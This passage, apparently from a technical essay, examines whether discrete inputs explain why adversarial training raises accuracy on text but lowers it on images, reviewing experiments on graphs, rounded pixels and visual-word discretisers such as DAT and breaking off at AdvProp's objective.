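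A defender could define the manifold more loosely, as a smooth surface passing through the embeddings of real words. A point between "good" and "great" would then lie close to the manifold even though no word is there. Some of Miyato and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this view. They used cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two embeddings and is zero when they point the same way. After adversarial training, the distance between "good" and "bad" had grown from 0.361 to 0.463, while the 15 nearest neighbours of "great" had moved closer to it, with their distances falling from 0.244–0.399 to 0.159–0.331. Short steps from a word should then lead more often towards words that keep the label.

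But the measurements show only where the words ended up, not the directions of the perturbations. Researchers could test the looser version by comparing the directions of embedding perturbations with the directions to suitable substitute words. Measuring distance alone wouldn't be enough, because Liu and colleagues limit the change in each embedding value to 0.00001, and a pixel change that small would also stay close to the image manifold.

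### Why gaps could remove the cost

Miyato and colleagues observed that one-hot vectors allow no tiny changes, and they gave this as a reason to perturb embeddings. They did not use it to explain why images behave differently, but it suggests an explanation, the gap argument. If no real texts are close to a given text, a model can become smooth around it without blurring a necessary distinction.

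Kong, Wu and colleagues (2020) make a related conjecture in *Robust Optimization as Data Augmentation for Large-scale Graphs*. They study networks that classify items in a graph, where an item's features are often yes-or-no entries recording which words occur in a text. They suggest that whether adversarial training helps or harms depends on whether the input distribution is discrete or continuous, not on the type of network. Their experiments offer some support, but they acknowledge that they have no theoretical justification.

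A small change to the model of Tsipras and colleagues shows how the argument could work. Their 10,000 weak features came from normal distributions with a mean of 0.04 in the direction of the correct label, and an attacker could reverse them all by shifting each one by 0.08. Suppose instead that each weak feature can only be +1 or −1, with the same mean:

$$x_i = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } \tfrac{1+\tau}{2} \\ -y & \text{with probability } \tfrac{1-\tau}{2} \end{cases} \qquad \tau = 0.04$$

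The numbers below are an illustration, not experimental results. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) analyses a general form of this model.

Each feature matches the label 52% of the time. Of 10,000 features, 5,200 match on average, with a standard deviation of 50. A majority vote over their signs fails only if fewer than 5,000 match, which is four standard deviations below the average. The vote is therefore right about 99.997% of the time, the same accuracy as averaging the normally distributed features.

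If the attacker now shifts every feature by 0.08, a +1 becomes 0.92 and a −1 becomes −0.92, so no sign changes and the vote stays the same. A robust classifier no longer has to give up its weak features, and the trade-off disappears.

An attacker who can replace symbols, however, can change the result. Reversing 200 features that match the label, 2% of the total, lowers the average number of matches to 5,000, and the vote is right about half the time. Reversing 400 lowers the average to 4,800, and the vote is almost always wrong.

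| Attack | Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Vote over signs | 99.997% |
| Shift all 10,000 features by 0.08 | Vote over signs | 99.997% |
| Shift all 10,000 features by 0.08 | Average of raw values | 0.003% |
| Reverse 200 features | Vote over signs | about 50% |
| Reverse 400 features | Vote over signs | 0.003% |

Reversing 400 of the 10,000 features changes each by 2, while shifting all 10,000 changes each by 0.08. The total change is 800 either way, but reversing concentrates it in fewer features. A discrete input space blocks attacks made of many tiny changes but not attacks made of a few large ones. Word-substitution attacks commonly replace 10% or 20% of the words, well above the 4% needed here.

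Large changes to a few pixels can alter the correct answer for an image, as a badly chosen synonym does for a review. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) changed an average of about 26 of the 784 pixels in handwritten digits from MNIST, with no limit on how much each pixel could change. People then saw a different digit in 55% of cases.

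Discrete inputs help only if the classifier rounds them or learns to do something equivalent. In the table's third row, a classifier that averages the raw values fails under the small shifts, just as it did with normally distributed features. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) proves that with features of +1 or −1, linear classifiers still need many examples to become robust, but a rounding step removes the need for extra data. A rounding layer also greatly reduced the data needed to train a robust network on MNIST.

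In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) used a training method that guarantees an upper limit on the error under any attack within a given budget. With a budget of 0.3, rounding every pixel in the MNIST images themselves to 0 or 1 lowered this limit from 37.7% to 3.0%. Clean accuracy on the rounded images was 97.65%.

Rounding can also discard differences that matter. Jacobsen and colleagues show two images that become identical when each pixel is rounded, even though people read one as a 1 and the other as a 4. No classifier that sees only the rounded versions can tell them apart.

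Even when it holds, the gap argument explains only why adversarial training might do no harm. If a language model rounded every embedding to the nearest word, Miyato and colleagues' perturbations would have no effect on its loss, and adversarial training would be the same as ordinary training. Real language models don't round, so the perturbations do raise the loss, and training smooths the model in the empty space between words. For accuracy to rise, that smoothing must also improve predictions on real texts, perhaps by reducing overfitting, and the gaps don't explain why it would.

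### Pixels have gaps too

The effect of discreteness depends on the size of the perturbation budget compared with the spacing between possible values. Pixel values are also discrete, and rounding would undo every pixel attack if the budget were less than half a level, but the usual budget is eight levels in each direction. Likewise, a large enough budget in embedding space would reach other words.

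Adversarial training is hard to compare fairly between images and language. For images, researchers choose a perturbation budget small enough that people barely notice the change. Kong and colleagues point out that no such standard exists for word embeddings or graph features, so researchers choose those budgets largely by trial and error.

The gap argument could instead apply to whole inputs. Perhaps photographs of cats and dogs lie so close together that smoothing around one blurs the boundary with the other, while texts with different labels are further apart. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked this for images by measuring the distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label. They defined distance as the largest difference at any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their datasets included SVHN,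 which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses some of ImageNet's classes.

| Dataset | Budget ε | Smallest distance between classes | Distance divided by ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

The figures leave out a few duplicate or very noisy images in the last two datasets. In every case the distance is more than twice the budget, so two images from different classes can't become identical even if an attacker changes both. This is also true on MNIST with the larger budget of 0.3 that many other studies use. Distances from test images to training images of another class were slightly larger.

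Yang and colleagues proved that with such gaps, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust. Suppose any two classes are at least 2r apart, and the classifier assigns each image to the class with the closest possible member. An attacker who moves an image by less than r leaves it within r of its own class and more than r from every other class, so the prediction stays correct. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106 (about 27/255), more than three times the change attackers are usually allowed.

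The proof applies to real photographs only if the gaps between classes in the dataset also exist for images outside it. It also doesn't show how to find the classifier, which would require knowing every possible image of each class. Still, the proof is strong evidence that overlap between classes doesn't force a trade-off on these datasets. Yang and colleagues add that the model of Tsipras and colleagues has no such gaps, because a normal distribution has no limits, so any set of weak features could belong to either class.

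Nonetheless, adversarial training lowered the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network from 93.8% to 83.5%. Like Raghunathan and colleagues' network, it fitted the training images almost perfectly but generalised poorly. Adding dropout raised its accuracy to 85.2%. On SVHN, dropout raised the accuracy of one robust training method from 92.4% to 95.2%, compared with 96.7% for ordinary training with dropout. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not inherent in the data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also finds that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise well, and stresses the amount of training data.

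Gaps between classes are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent the loss of accuracy. In the example with 10,000 features of +1 or −1, every combination of signs can occur with either label, so there is no gap between the classes. But the vote remains accurate under small shifts because there is a gap between the possible values of each feature.

### What remains of the gap argument

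Discrete inputs may still matter in a narrower way, by limiting where a classifier can get its information. A faint texture in an image may change thousands of pixel values by only a few levels each, so an attacker who can change each pixel by eight levels can erase it. Text has no equivalent, because a word can't be slightly present. Adversarial training with small continuous changes would then lower accuracy on images by making the network ignore faint patterns, but would have little effect on accuracy on text.

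Ding and colleagues provide evidence that the spacing of pixel values affects robustness even when the distance between classes is the same. They blurred MNIST digits to create intermediate greys and compared them with black-and-white digits. They reduced the contrast of the black-and-white digits until the average distance between neighbouring images of different classes was the same in both sets. After adversarial training, robust accuracy was 91.3% on the blurred digits and 98.6% on the low-contrast ones. The low-contrast digits had only two pixel values, about 0.09 and 0.91, and a perturbation of at most 0.3 can't move either past the midpoint.

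Ding and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment is more informative about clean accuracy. They pushed pixel values towards 0 and 1 in stages, and at each stage trained new networks with and without PGD attacks of up to 8/255.

| Version of CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
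| Saturation level 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| Saturation level 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| Saturation level 64 | 89.6% | 79.5% | 79.3% |
| Every value 0 or 1 | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 9.6 points compared with ordinary training on the original images, but by only 0.3 points on fully binary images. The difference shrank because ordinary training lost even more accuracy on binary images than adversarial training did, which fell from 85.4% to 80.0%. The result is therefore not clear support for the gap argument.

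The intermediate stages suggest why. At level 16, the original pixel values 0.7 and 0.9 become about 0.95 and 0.99. A network can still tell them apart, and ordinary training reached 92.9% accuracy. But an attacker who can move each value by 0.03 can make them identical, and adversarial training reached only 79.9%, about the same as on binary images. The adversarially trained network had probably stopped using the faint differences between shades. Full rounding then removed those differences, so the ordinary network couldn't use them either.

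The results on Fashion-MNIST were more favorable to discreteness. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 92.7% to 81.2% on the original pictures, but only from 88.3% to 87.2% on versions reduced to black-and-white outlines. The adversarially trained network was therefore six points more accurate on the discrete images than on the originals, though still less accurate than an ordinary network trained on the originals.

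In language, though, adversarial training has often produced higher accuracy than ordinary training on the same inputs. Among Ding and colleagues' binary datasets, only black-and-white MNIST digits showed a similar gain, with clean accuracy rising from 98.5% to 98.9%. When they repeated the comparison with networks of other sizes, adversarial training did no better than ordinary training, so the gain probably reflects an unusually poor run of ordinary training.

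## What happens when discreteness is taken away or added?

Experiments that vary how discrete the inputs are only weakly support the discrete-input explanation. In one small test, adversarial training helped with discrete features but hurt once noise was added to them. Making images more discrete reduced the usual loss of accuracy from adversarial training, and in some cases produced a gain. But where researchers measured what contributed to such a gain, most of it did not come from the adversarial step.

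### Perturbing the features of a graph

Kong and colleagues' work on graph networks led them to conjecture that the input distribution decides whether adversarial training helps. These networks classify each item, called a node, using its own features and those of the nodes linked to it. In the dataset ogbn-products, the nodes are 2.4 million products sold on Amazon, and a link joins two products that customers buy together. The task is to sort the products into 47 categories using features computed from their descriptions.

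The FLAG method applies FreeLB's procedure to node features and leaves the links between nodes unchanged. It runs the network three times for each update. It first changes every feature by a random amount of at most α, then moves every feature by α twice. Unlike FreeLB, it has no projection step, so a feature can end up as far as 3α from its original value.

The table shows test scores for four types of graph network without and with FLAG, averaged over ten runs. The ogbn-arxiv dataset contains computer science papers linked by citations, and ogbn-proteins contains proteins linked by biological associations. ROC-AUC is the percentage chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

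| Network | ogbn-products (accuracy) | ogbn-arxiv (accuracy) | ogbn-proteins (ROC-AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | not reported | 71.74 → 72.04 | 72.51 → 71.71 |
| GraphSAGE | 78.70 → 79.36 | 71.49 → 72.19 | 77.68 → 76.57 |
| GAT | 79.45 → 81.76 | 73.65 → 73.71 | not reported |
| DeeperGCN | 80.98 → 81.93 | 71.92 → 72.14 | 85.80 → 85.96 |

The gain of 2.3 points for GAT on ogbn-products is about ten standard errors, so chance can't explain it. GAT was already using dropout, without which it scored only 75.67%. Training on the final point of an eight-step PGD attack also helped, but less, giving an accuracy of 80.96%. The two drops on ogbn-proteins are smaller but also well outside the variation between runs.

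To check whether the benefit was specific to graph networks, Kong and colleagues applied FLAG to a plain network that ignores the graph's links. Its accuracy rose from 61.06% to 62.41% on ogbn-products and from 55.50% to 56.02% on ogbn-arxiv. Adversarial training on images lowers the accuracy of such plain networks, so the researchers concluded that the difference must come from the data rather than the architecture.

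### Continuous features gained too

The features in ogbn-products can take almost any value, although Kong and colleagues describe them as yes-or-no entries for words. According to Open Graph Benchmark's *Node Property Prediction* page, the dataset's makers started from word counts and used principal component analysis to reduce them to 100 numbers per product. Each number is a weighted sum over the whole vocabulary.

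The features in ogbn-arxiv are continuous as well. According to *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020), each paper's features are the average of the embeddings of the words in its title and abstract. In a text of 150 words, replacing one word moves that average by only 1/150 of the distance between the two words' embeddings. Averaging therefore makes the features nearly continuous, even though the texts are discrete.

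FLAG raised accuracy on two datasets with continuous features, which counts against the conjecture. On a third, ogbn-proteins, it lowered the scores of GCN and GraphSAGE but slightly raised DeeperGCN's. The nodes in this dataset have no features of their own, so the models used the eight confidence values attached to each protein's links. GCN and GraphSAGE took their average, while DeeperGCN took their sum. Both the averages and the sums are continuous, so the difference in results must come from something else, such as the network or the scale of the features.

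Kong and colleagues also tested FLAG on molecules, which have discrete features such as atom type. They converted the features to embeddings and perturbed those, as FreeLB does with words. The score rose in nine of ten comparisons on two molecular datasets, usually by 0.5 to 1.3 points. FLAG helped about as much on these discrete features as on the continuous ones in ogbn-products and ogbn-arxiv.

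A separate problem is that the gains on ogbn-products and ogbn-arxiv were measured on inputs that differ from the training data, whereas clean accuracy concerns inputs from the same source. In ogbn-products, the training set is the best-selling 8% of products, the validation set is the next 2%, and the test set is everything else. Open Graph Benchmark reports that GraphSAGE scored 78.50% on this split but 88.20% on a random split with the same proportions. In ogbn-arxiv, the training papers date from 2017 or earlier and the test papers from 2019 or later.

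Adversarial training in pixel space can also produce gains of that sort. Mao and colleagues compared ResNet50 networks, a standard convolutional design, that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with different perturbation budgets. Training with a budget of 1/255 lowered clean accuracy from 76.13% to 72.05%, but it raised accuracy on ImageNet-R, a collection of cartoons, paintings and other renditions of the same objects, from 36.17% to 40.13%. FLAG's results on ogbn-products may be more like the gain on ImageNet-R than the drop in clean accuracy.

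### Adding noise to discrete features

Kong and colleagues' most direct test used Cora, a network of scientific papers linked by citations. Its features are discrete, since each entry records whether a word occurs in the paper. They trained a GCN with one-step FGSM attacks and compared it with one trained normally. On the original features, the adversarially trained GCN was more accurate. They then added Gaussian noise to the features, which made the zeros and ones continuous, and repeated the comparison. As the noise grew, the advantage disappeared and FGSM training began to lower accuracy.

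This is the right kind of experiment because it changes only the inputs and keeps the task, network and attack the same. But it was a single test on a dataset that Open Graph Benchmark counts among the "extremely small" ones, and it used the weakest common attack. Noise makes the features continuous, but it also destroys information.

Suppose a paper uses 20 words from a vocabulary of 1,000. If noise is added to the features, the network can recover the original values by rounding each one at 0.5, as long as the noise rarely pushes a value across that threshold.

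| Standard deviation of the noise | Absent words that look present | Present words that still look present |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 of 980 | 20 of 20 |
| 0.25 | 22 of 980 | 20 of 20 |
| 0.5 | 155 of 980 | 17 of 20 |

Kong and colleagues found that adversarial training became harmful only as the noise increased. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 already makes the features continuous without losing any information, while at 0.5, false words outnumber real ones by nine to one. If continuity itself caused the harm, adversarial training should have become harmful as soon as there was any noise.

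That pattern is consistent with the gap argument, which predicts trouble once the noise and the attack together can move a value across the threshold. It is equally consistent with a simpler explanation, in which noise turns each word into a weak, normally distributed feature like those in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, and adversarial training then makes the network ignore features it needs. Separating the two explanations would require features that are continuous but still easy to read. For instance, each 0 could be replaced with a random value between 0 and 0.4, and each 1 with a random value between 0.6 and 1.

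### Fewer colours

The simplest way to add discreteness to an image is to round its colours. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) studied this as a defence in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, and also reported clean accuracy with and without adversarial training. They rounded each of the three colour channels to between 2 and 32 levels and retrained the networks on the rounded images. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255 before the rounding. GTSRB is a set of photographs of German traffic signs.

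| Levels per channel | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarial | GTSRB, ordinary | GTSRB, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (original) | 95.01 | 87.25 | 97.35 | 94.11 |
| 32 | 94.81 | 87.60 | 97.43 | 94.92 |
| 16 | 94.22 | 87.65 | 97.15 | 94.96 |
| 8 | 92.27 | 87.24 | 95.39 | 93.80 |
| 2 | 80.38 | 78.35 | 68.70 | 70.93 |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowers accuracy by 7.8 points with the original colours, 6.6 with 16 levels and 2.0 with two. The gap shrinks mostly because the ordinary network gets worse, as it did when Ding and colleagues pushed pixel values towards 0 and 1.

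Moderate rounding changes little because it leaves the attacker many options. With 16 levels, the thresholds between levels are 17 apart, so every value is within 8.5 of one. If pixel values were spread evenly, an attacker with a budget of 8 could move about 94% of them to a different level. This falls to 44% with eight levels and 6% with two. Only very coarse rounding removes most of the attacker's options, and it also removes much of the picture's content.

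On GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset, the adversarially trained network was 2.2 points more accurate than the ordinary one when images had two levels per channel. Chen and colleagues also tried palettes chosen to suit each dataset, and the same reversal appeared on GTSRB. Adversarial training raised accuracy by 3.1, 0.9 and 1.2 points with palettes of two, five and ten colours, and lowered it by 0.1 points with 50 colours.

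In these cases adversarial training did raise clean accuracy on discrete images, although all of the networks involved were at least 11 points less accurate than an ordinary network on the original photographs. But the discreteness may not be the reason. Each network started from one that Chen and colleagues had already trained on the original images, and the adversarially trained one already coped better with reduced colours. With two levels per channel and no retraining, it scored 68.43%, against 61.91% for the ordinarily trained one. Rounding to two levels is itself a large disturbance, so the network trained to withstand disturbances started with an advantage.

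Kong and colleagues cite MNIST, whose digits are nearly black and white, as a case where adversarial training helps, because Tsipras and colleagues had found small gains there with small perturbation budgets. But when Chen and colleagues rounded the digits to pure black and white and used a budget of 0.3, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 99.09% to 98.49%.

Another encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones followed by zeros, like the mercury in a thermometer, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gave lower robust accuracy with this encoding than without it.

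Chen and colleagues attribute these failures to how pixel values cluster. Rounding gives robustness with little loss of detail if the values fall into well-separated groups, as they do in MNIST. Photographs have no such groups, so a small palette discards detail, while a large one puts the colours so close together that an attacker can switch between them. Chen and colleagues expect the same problem if a method rounds patches of pixels instead of single ones.

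### Rebuilding images from visual words

Mao and colleagues did work with patches. Their method, discrete adversarial training (DAT), uses an image generator called VQGAN. An encoder turns each patch of an image into a short vector, and VQGAN replaces that vector with the nearest one in a codebook, a fixed list of vectors called visual words. A decoder then turns the grid of visual words back into a picture. In the main experiments, the codebook has 16,384 entries and each word in the grid stands for an area of 8 by 8 pixels, so a 224 by 224 pixel picture becomes a grid of 784 words.

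If Q stands for this whole process of encoding, replacing and decoding, DAT's objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta} L\big(\theta,\, Q(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

It differs from the usual min-max problem in that Q comes between the attack and the classifier, and in that δ has no explicit limit. For each batch of images, training goes as follows:

1. Rebuild each image x from visual words to get Q(x).
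2. Run the classifier on Q(x) and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to its pixels.
3. Multiply the gradient by a step size α, normally 0.1, and add the result to the pixels of the original image.
4. Rebuild the altered image from visual words.
5. Train the classifier on the rebuilt image, with the original label.

The fourth step makes the attack discrete. As a simplified example, suppose a patch's vector is a single number and the codebook contains only 0 and 1. Moving a patch from 0.2 to 0.3 has no effect, because both values round to 0, but moving it from 0.45 to 0.55 switches it from 0 to 1, and the decoder draws something different there. At the normal step size, about 30 of the 784 words in the grid change (3.8%).

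The third step uses a shortcut because choosing the nearest word is discontinuous and has no useful gradient, and computing one through the encoder and decoder would more than triple the memory and computation. Mao and colleagues instead assume that the rebuilt image is nearly identical to the original and use the same gradient for both. They don't search through words as text attacks do, because there are too many combinations and a visual codebook has no synonyms. The method therefore has no check that a swap preserves the picture's meaning, other than keeping the step small.

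The classifier is an ordinary image network that takes pixels and never receives visual words. After training, Mao and colleagues discard VQGAN and test the classifier on unmodified photographs. When they instead used VQGAN to rebuild the test images too, clean accuracy fell from 76.52% to 74.80% for ResNet50 and from 81.46% to 80.12% for a vision transformer. The classifier should have done better on the rebuilt images if discrete input were valuable in itself, though rebuilding an image also removes some detail.

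DAT raised ImageNet validation accuracy for every classifier tested. ViT-B/16 and ViT-Huge are transformers that read an image as a sequence of patches. DeepAugment and AugMix are ways of distorting training images.

| Classifier | Without DAT | With DAT |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.13 | 76.52 |
| ResNet50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.82 | 77.10 |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.91 | 81.46 |
| ViT-Huge (MAE-H) | 86.90 | 87.02 |

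The validation set has 50,000 images, so the gains range from 60 more correct answers for ViT-Huge to 775 for ViT-B/16. The second row slightly overstates DAT's gain, because DeepAugment without AugMix had already reached 76.66%. By contrast, ordinary pixel-space adversarial training with a budget of 4/255 lowered ResNet50's accuracy to 63.86%.

DAT also defends against much smaller perturbations than standard adversarial training does, which explains part of its advantage in clean accuracy. Mao and colleagues tested it under AutoAttack with budgets of at most 1/255, a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget. Accuracy can also improve without visual words. Pyramid adversarial training, which perturbs pixels, raised the accuracy of the same ViT-B/16 to 81.68%, and AdvProp raised that of ResNet50 to 77.59%.

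### Are DAT's images closer to real ones?

Mao and colleagues argue that the gains arise because DAT's altered images are closer to the distribution of real photographs than images altered by pixel attacks are. One of their two main measurements uses batch normalisation, a layer that rescales a network's internal signals by their mean and variance over a batch of images. For 1,000 batches, they correlated these statistics for the unaltered images with those for the altered ones, at the last such layer of a ResNet50. The correlations peaked at 0.95 with DAT, higher than with pixel-space attacks.

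The other is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of images by the features a trained network extracts from them. A lower FID means the sets are more alike. DAT's images had an FID of 14.65, compared with 65.18 for images from a pixel attack.

Both measurements support the claim that the images are realistic, but they are weaker evidence about why accuracy rose. Unrealistic images may lower accuracy through batch normalisation, by distorting the averages that the network later applies to real images. But ViT-B/16 has no batch normalisation, and it gained four times as much as ResNet50. In experiments on graphs, Kong and colleagues kept separate statistics for altered and unaltered inputs, and accuracy rose by at most 0.07 points.

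The realism also doesn't have to come from discreteness. VQGAN's decoder was trained to produce convincing pictures, and it turns almost any grid of visual words into one. Stutz and colleagues used generators with continuous settings and still got realistic attacks and higher accuracy.

### Where the gain comes from

An ablation in the appendix of Mao and colleagues' paper separates the steps of DAT for ResNet50. One version rebuilds the training images from visual words without changing any of the words. Another replaces 3.8% of the words at random, and the rest replace words adversarially, with increasing step sizes.

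| Training images | Words changed | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | none | 76.13 | 12.19 | 36.17 |
| Rebuilt only | 0% | 76.38 | 23.94 | 38.41 |
| Rebuilt, random swaps | 3.8% | 76.47 | 29.01 | 40.19 |
| DAT, α = 0.1 | 3.8% | 76.52 | 30.66 | 41.90 |
| DAT, α = 0.2 | 7% | 75.93 | 34.47 | 40.27 |
| DAT, α = 0.4 | 13% | 74.28 | 36.20 | 38.75 |

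Clean accuracy rises by 0.39 points in total. Rebuilding the images accounts for 0.25 of that, swapping words at random adds 0.09, and choosing the swaps adversarially adds the remaining 0.05, or 25 images out of 50,000. The adversarial step helps more on robustness tests, adding 1.7 points both under FGSM and on ImageNet-R.

Even the total may be within the variation between training runs, which Mao and colleagues don't report. In another experiment, they limited the change to each pixel before rebuilding the image. With a limit of 1/255, clean accuracy was 76.10%. This version is intermediate between rebuilding alone and full DAT, so its accuracy should fall between theirs, but it was about 0.3 points below rebuilding alone and 0.4 below DAT. Differences of a few tenths of a point are evidently hard to interpret here. The gain of 1.55 points for ViT-B/16 is much less likely to be chance.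 They report that models trained without the adversarial step have high clean accuracy in this case as well.

The trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy returns as the attack gets stronger. At a step size of α = 0.4, DAT changes 13% of the visual words, similar to the 10% or 20% of words that text attacks may replace. ResNet50's robustness to FGSM is highest at this step size, but its clean accuracy is 1.9 points lower than with ordinary training. ResNet50 therefore loses clean accuracy as it gains robustness, whether the attack changes visual words or pixels. ViT-B/16 lost little accuracy at the same step size, so the loss depends partly on the network.

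Mao and colleagues also trained ResNet50 with five different discretisers. In the table, FID measures how closely the rebuilt images resemble the originals.

| Discretiser | Pixels per word | Codebook size | FID | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQGAN, trained on OpenImages | 8 × 8 | 16,384 | 1.14 | 76.52 |
| VQGAN, trained on OpenImages | 8 × 8 | 256 | 1.49 | 76.52 |
| VQGAN, trained on ImageNet | 16 × 16 | 16,384 | 4.98 | 75.88 |
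| VQGAN, trained on OpenImages | 16 × 16 | 16,384 | 5.15 | 75.65 |
| DALL-E | 8 × 8 | 8,192 | 32.01 | 75.23 |

Three of the five discretisers give accuracy below the 76.13% of ordinary training, though all five are equally discrete in that they use a finite list of words. Shrinking the codebook from 16,384 entries to 256 makes the images far more discrete but leaves clean accuracy unchanged. Accuracy instead follows the quality of the rebuilt images, and ranking the five discretisers by either measure gives the same order. A poor discretiser distorts the images the classifier trains on, while a good one keeps them close to the originals.

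A supporter of the practice argument could accept all of this, since that argument needs altered inputs that might really occur. On that reading, DAT is evidence that realistic alterations do no harm and sometimes help, but it doesn't show that the alterations have to be discrete.

### Discrete inputs without an attack

A year before DAT, a different team fed discrete inputs directly to an image classifier. In *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness*, Mao, Jiang and colleagues (2021) encoded each image patch as a visual word and gave the word's embedding to a vision transformer, much as a language model receives tokens. They trained one version on visual words alone and another on visual words plus the usual pixel information, both without adversarial training.

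| Network | Pixels only | Visual words only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 75.21 | 72.42 | 77.03 |
| ViT-B | 78.73 | 78.67 | 79.48 |
| MLP-Mixer | 68.33 | 68.00 | 69.23 |
| ViT-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 84.20 | 83.40 | 84.43 |

Visual words alone lowered clean accuracy in all four cases, slightly in some and clearly in others, although they raised it for two weaker baselines, by 1.3 and 3.0 points. Adding them to the pixels raised it every time, by 0.2 to 1.8 points. For ViT-B the gain was 0.75 points, about half of what DAT achieved with a similar network. Visual words can therefore provide some benefit without an attacker, which is consistent with DAT's own ablation.

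Discreteness had a much larger effect on shifted images. ViT-B's accuracy rose from 38.15% to 48.82% on ImageNet-R and from 28.60% to 39.10% on a set of sketches when it received only visual words, probably because the codebook keeps an object's shape and loses its fine texture. Other test images combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. On these, the share of ViT-B's answers based on shape rose from 0.42 to 0.62 when it received visual words as well as pixels, compared with 0.96 for people.

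Mao, Jiang and colleagues also ran a control that Kong's team and the DAT team did not. They replaced the transformer's visual words with continuous features from a convolutional network, which also summarise large parts of the image, and the improvement on shifted images disappeared. Since both inputs were learned summaries of the same image, this is the best evidence in these experiments that discreteness itself can change what an image classifier learns.

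Adding visual words also made the networks rely far more on the arrangement of patches. Without information about where each patch belongs, ViT-B's accuracy on ImageNet fell by a relative 2.8% with pixels alone, but by 29% with visual words added. A single visual word carries too little detail to identify an object, so the network has to combine many of them. This matches the narrower version of the gap argument, in which discrete inputs keep a classifier from relying on faint patterns. A network that never depended on such patterns should lose less from adversarial training. Neither team tested this, which would require training the words-only transformer against an attacker who swaps its visual words.

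## When does adversarial training make image classifiers more accurate?

Adversarial training can make image classifiers more accurate, usually when the training data also includes unaltered images. On ImageNet, methods that perturb ordinary pixel values have raised clean accuracy by 0.2 to about 2 points, roughly as much as embedding perturbations add to language models. The pixels were no more discrete than in experiments where accuracy fell, so discreteness cannot explain the gains.

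### Handwritten digits and unlabelled images

Goodfellow and colleagues reported an early gain on MNIST. Their network already used dropout, and they trained it on unaltered and FGSM images together. The error rate fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten fewer mistakes on 10,000 test digits. They then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted and its error rate was 1.14%. With adversarial training, its average error rate over five runs was 0.78%, though they also changed the rule for when to stop training.

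A supporter of the discrete-input explanation could cite this result as evidence, because MNIST digits are almost black and white. Goodfellow and colleagues call them "essentially binary" and justify their large budget of 0.25 by noting that a change of that size can't turn ink into blank paper. But the practice argument does not fit this result, because training on the altered digits helped even though they describe them as "unlikely to occur naturally".

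The amount of training data also matters. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on only a few examples, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST and less so on CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. The gain shrank as they added examples and eventually became a loss. They argue that a small dataset doesn't contain enough information to learn a good ordinary classifier, so training the classifier to ignore small changes to the image helps. With plenty of data, this constraint is no longer needed, and it keeps the classifier from using some helpful features.

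Virtual adversarial training, the variant that needs no labels, has worked on images as well as text. Miyato and colleagues adapted it to word embeddings in 2016, and Miyato, Maeda and colleagues tested it on image datasets in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017). Both use the same objective, which penalizes changes in the model's prediction.

They illustrate the method with clusters of points on a plane. Early in training, the classifier's boundary ran through a cluster, so neighbouring points got different labels. The penalty is largest near the boundary, because a small step there changes the prediction most. Training therefore pushes the boundary towards the empty space between clusters. The method only requires gaps between the classes, which Yang and colleagues also found in image datasets.

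On CIFAR-10 and SVHN with few labels, the method matched or beat the best semi-supervised methods of its time. As with the IMDB reviews, some of that benefit comes from the unlabelled data itself. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) reports that earlier gains on images had appeared only on small datasets such as MNIST or in this kind of semi-supervised training.

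### AdvProp keeps two sets of statistics

Xie and colleagues tried to improve accuracy using all of ImageNet, with labels and no extra data. They used EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks ranging from the small B0 to the large B7. Training only on PGD examples with a budget of 4/255 lowered B3's clean accuracy from 81.7% to 78.2%.

Researchers suspected that altered and unaltered images were too different for a network trained on one to do well on the other. To test this, they trained networks on altered images for 175 passes through the data, then on unaltered images for the remaining passes. B3's accuracy recovered to 81.5%, just below what it achieved with ordinary training, and B7's reached 84.8%, 0.3 points above its ordinary result.

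Their method, AdvProp, trains on both kinds at once:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

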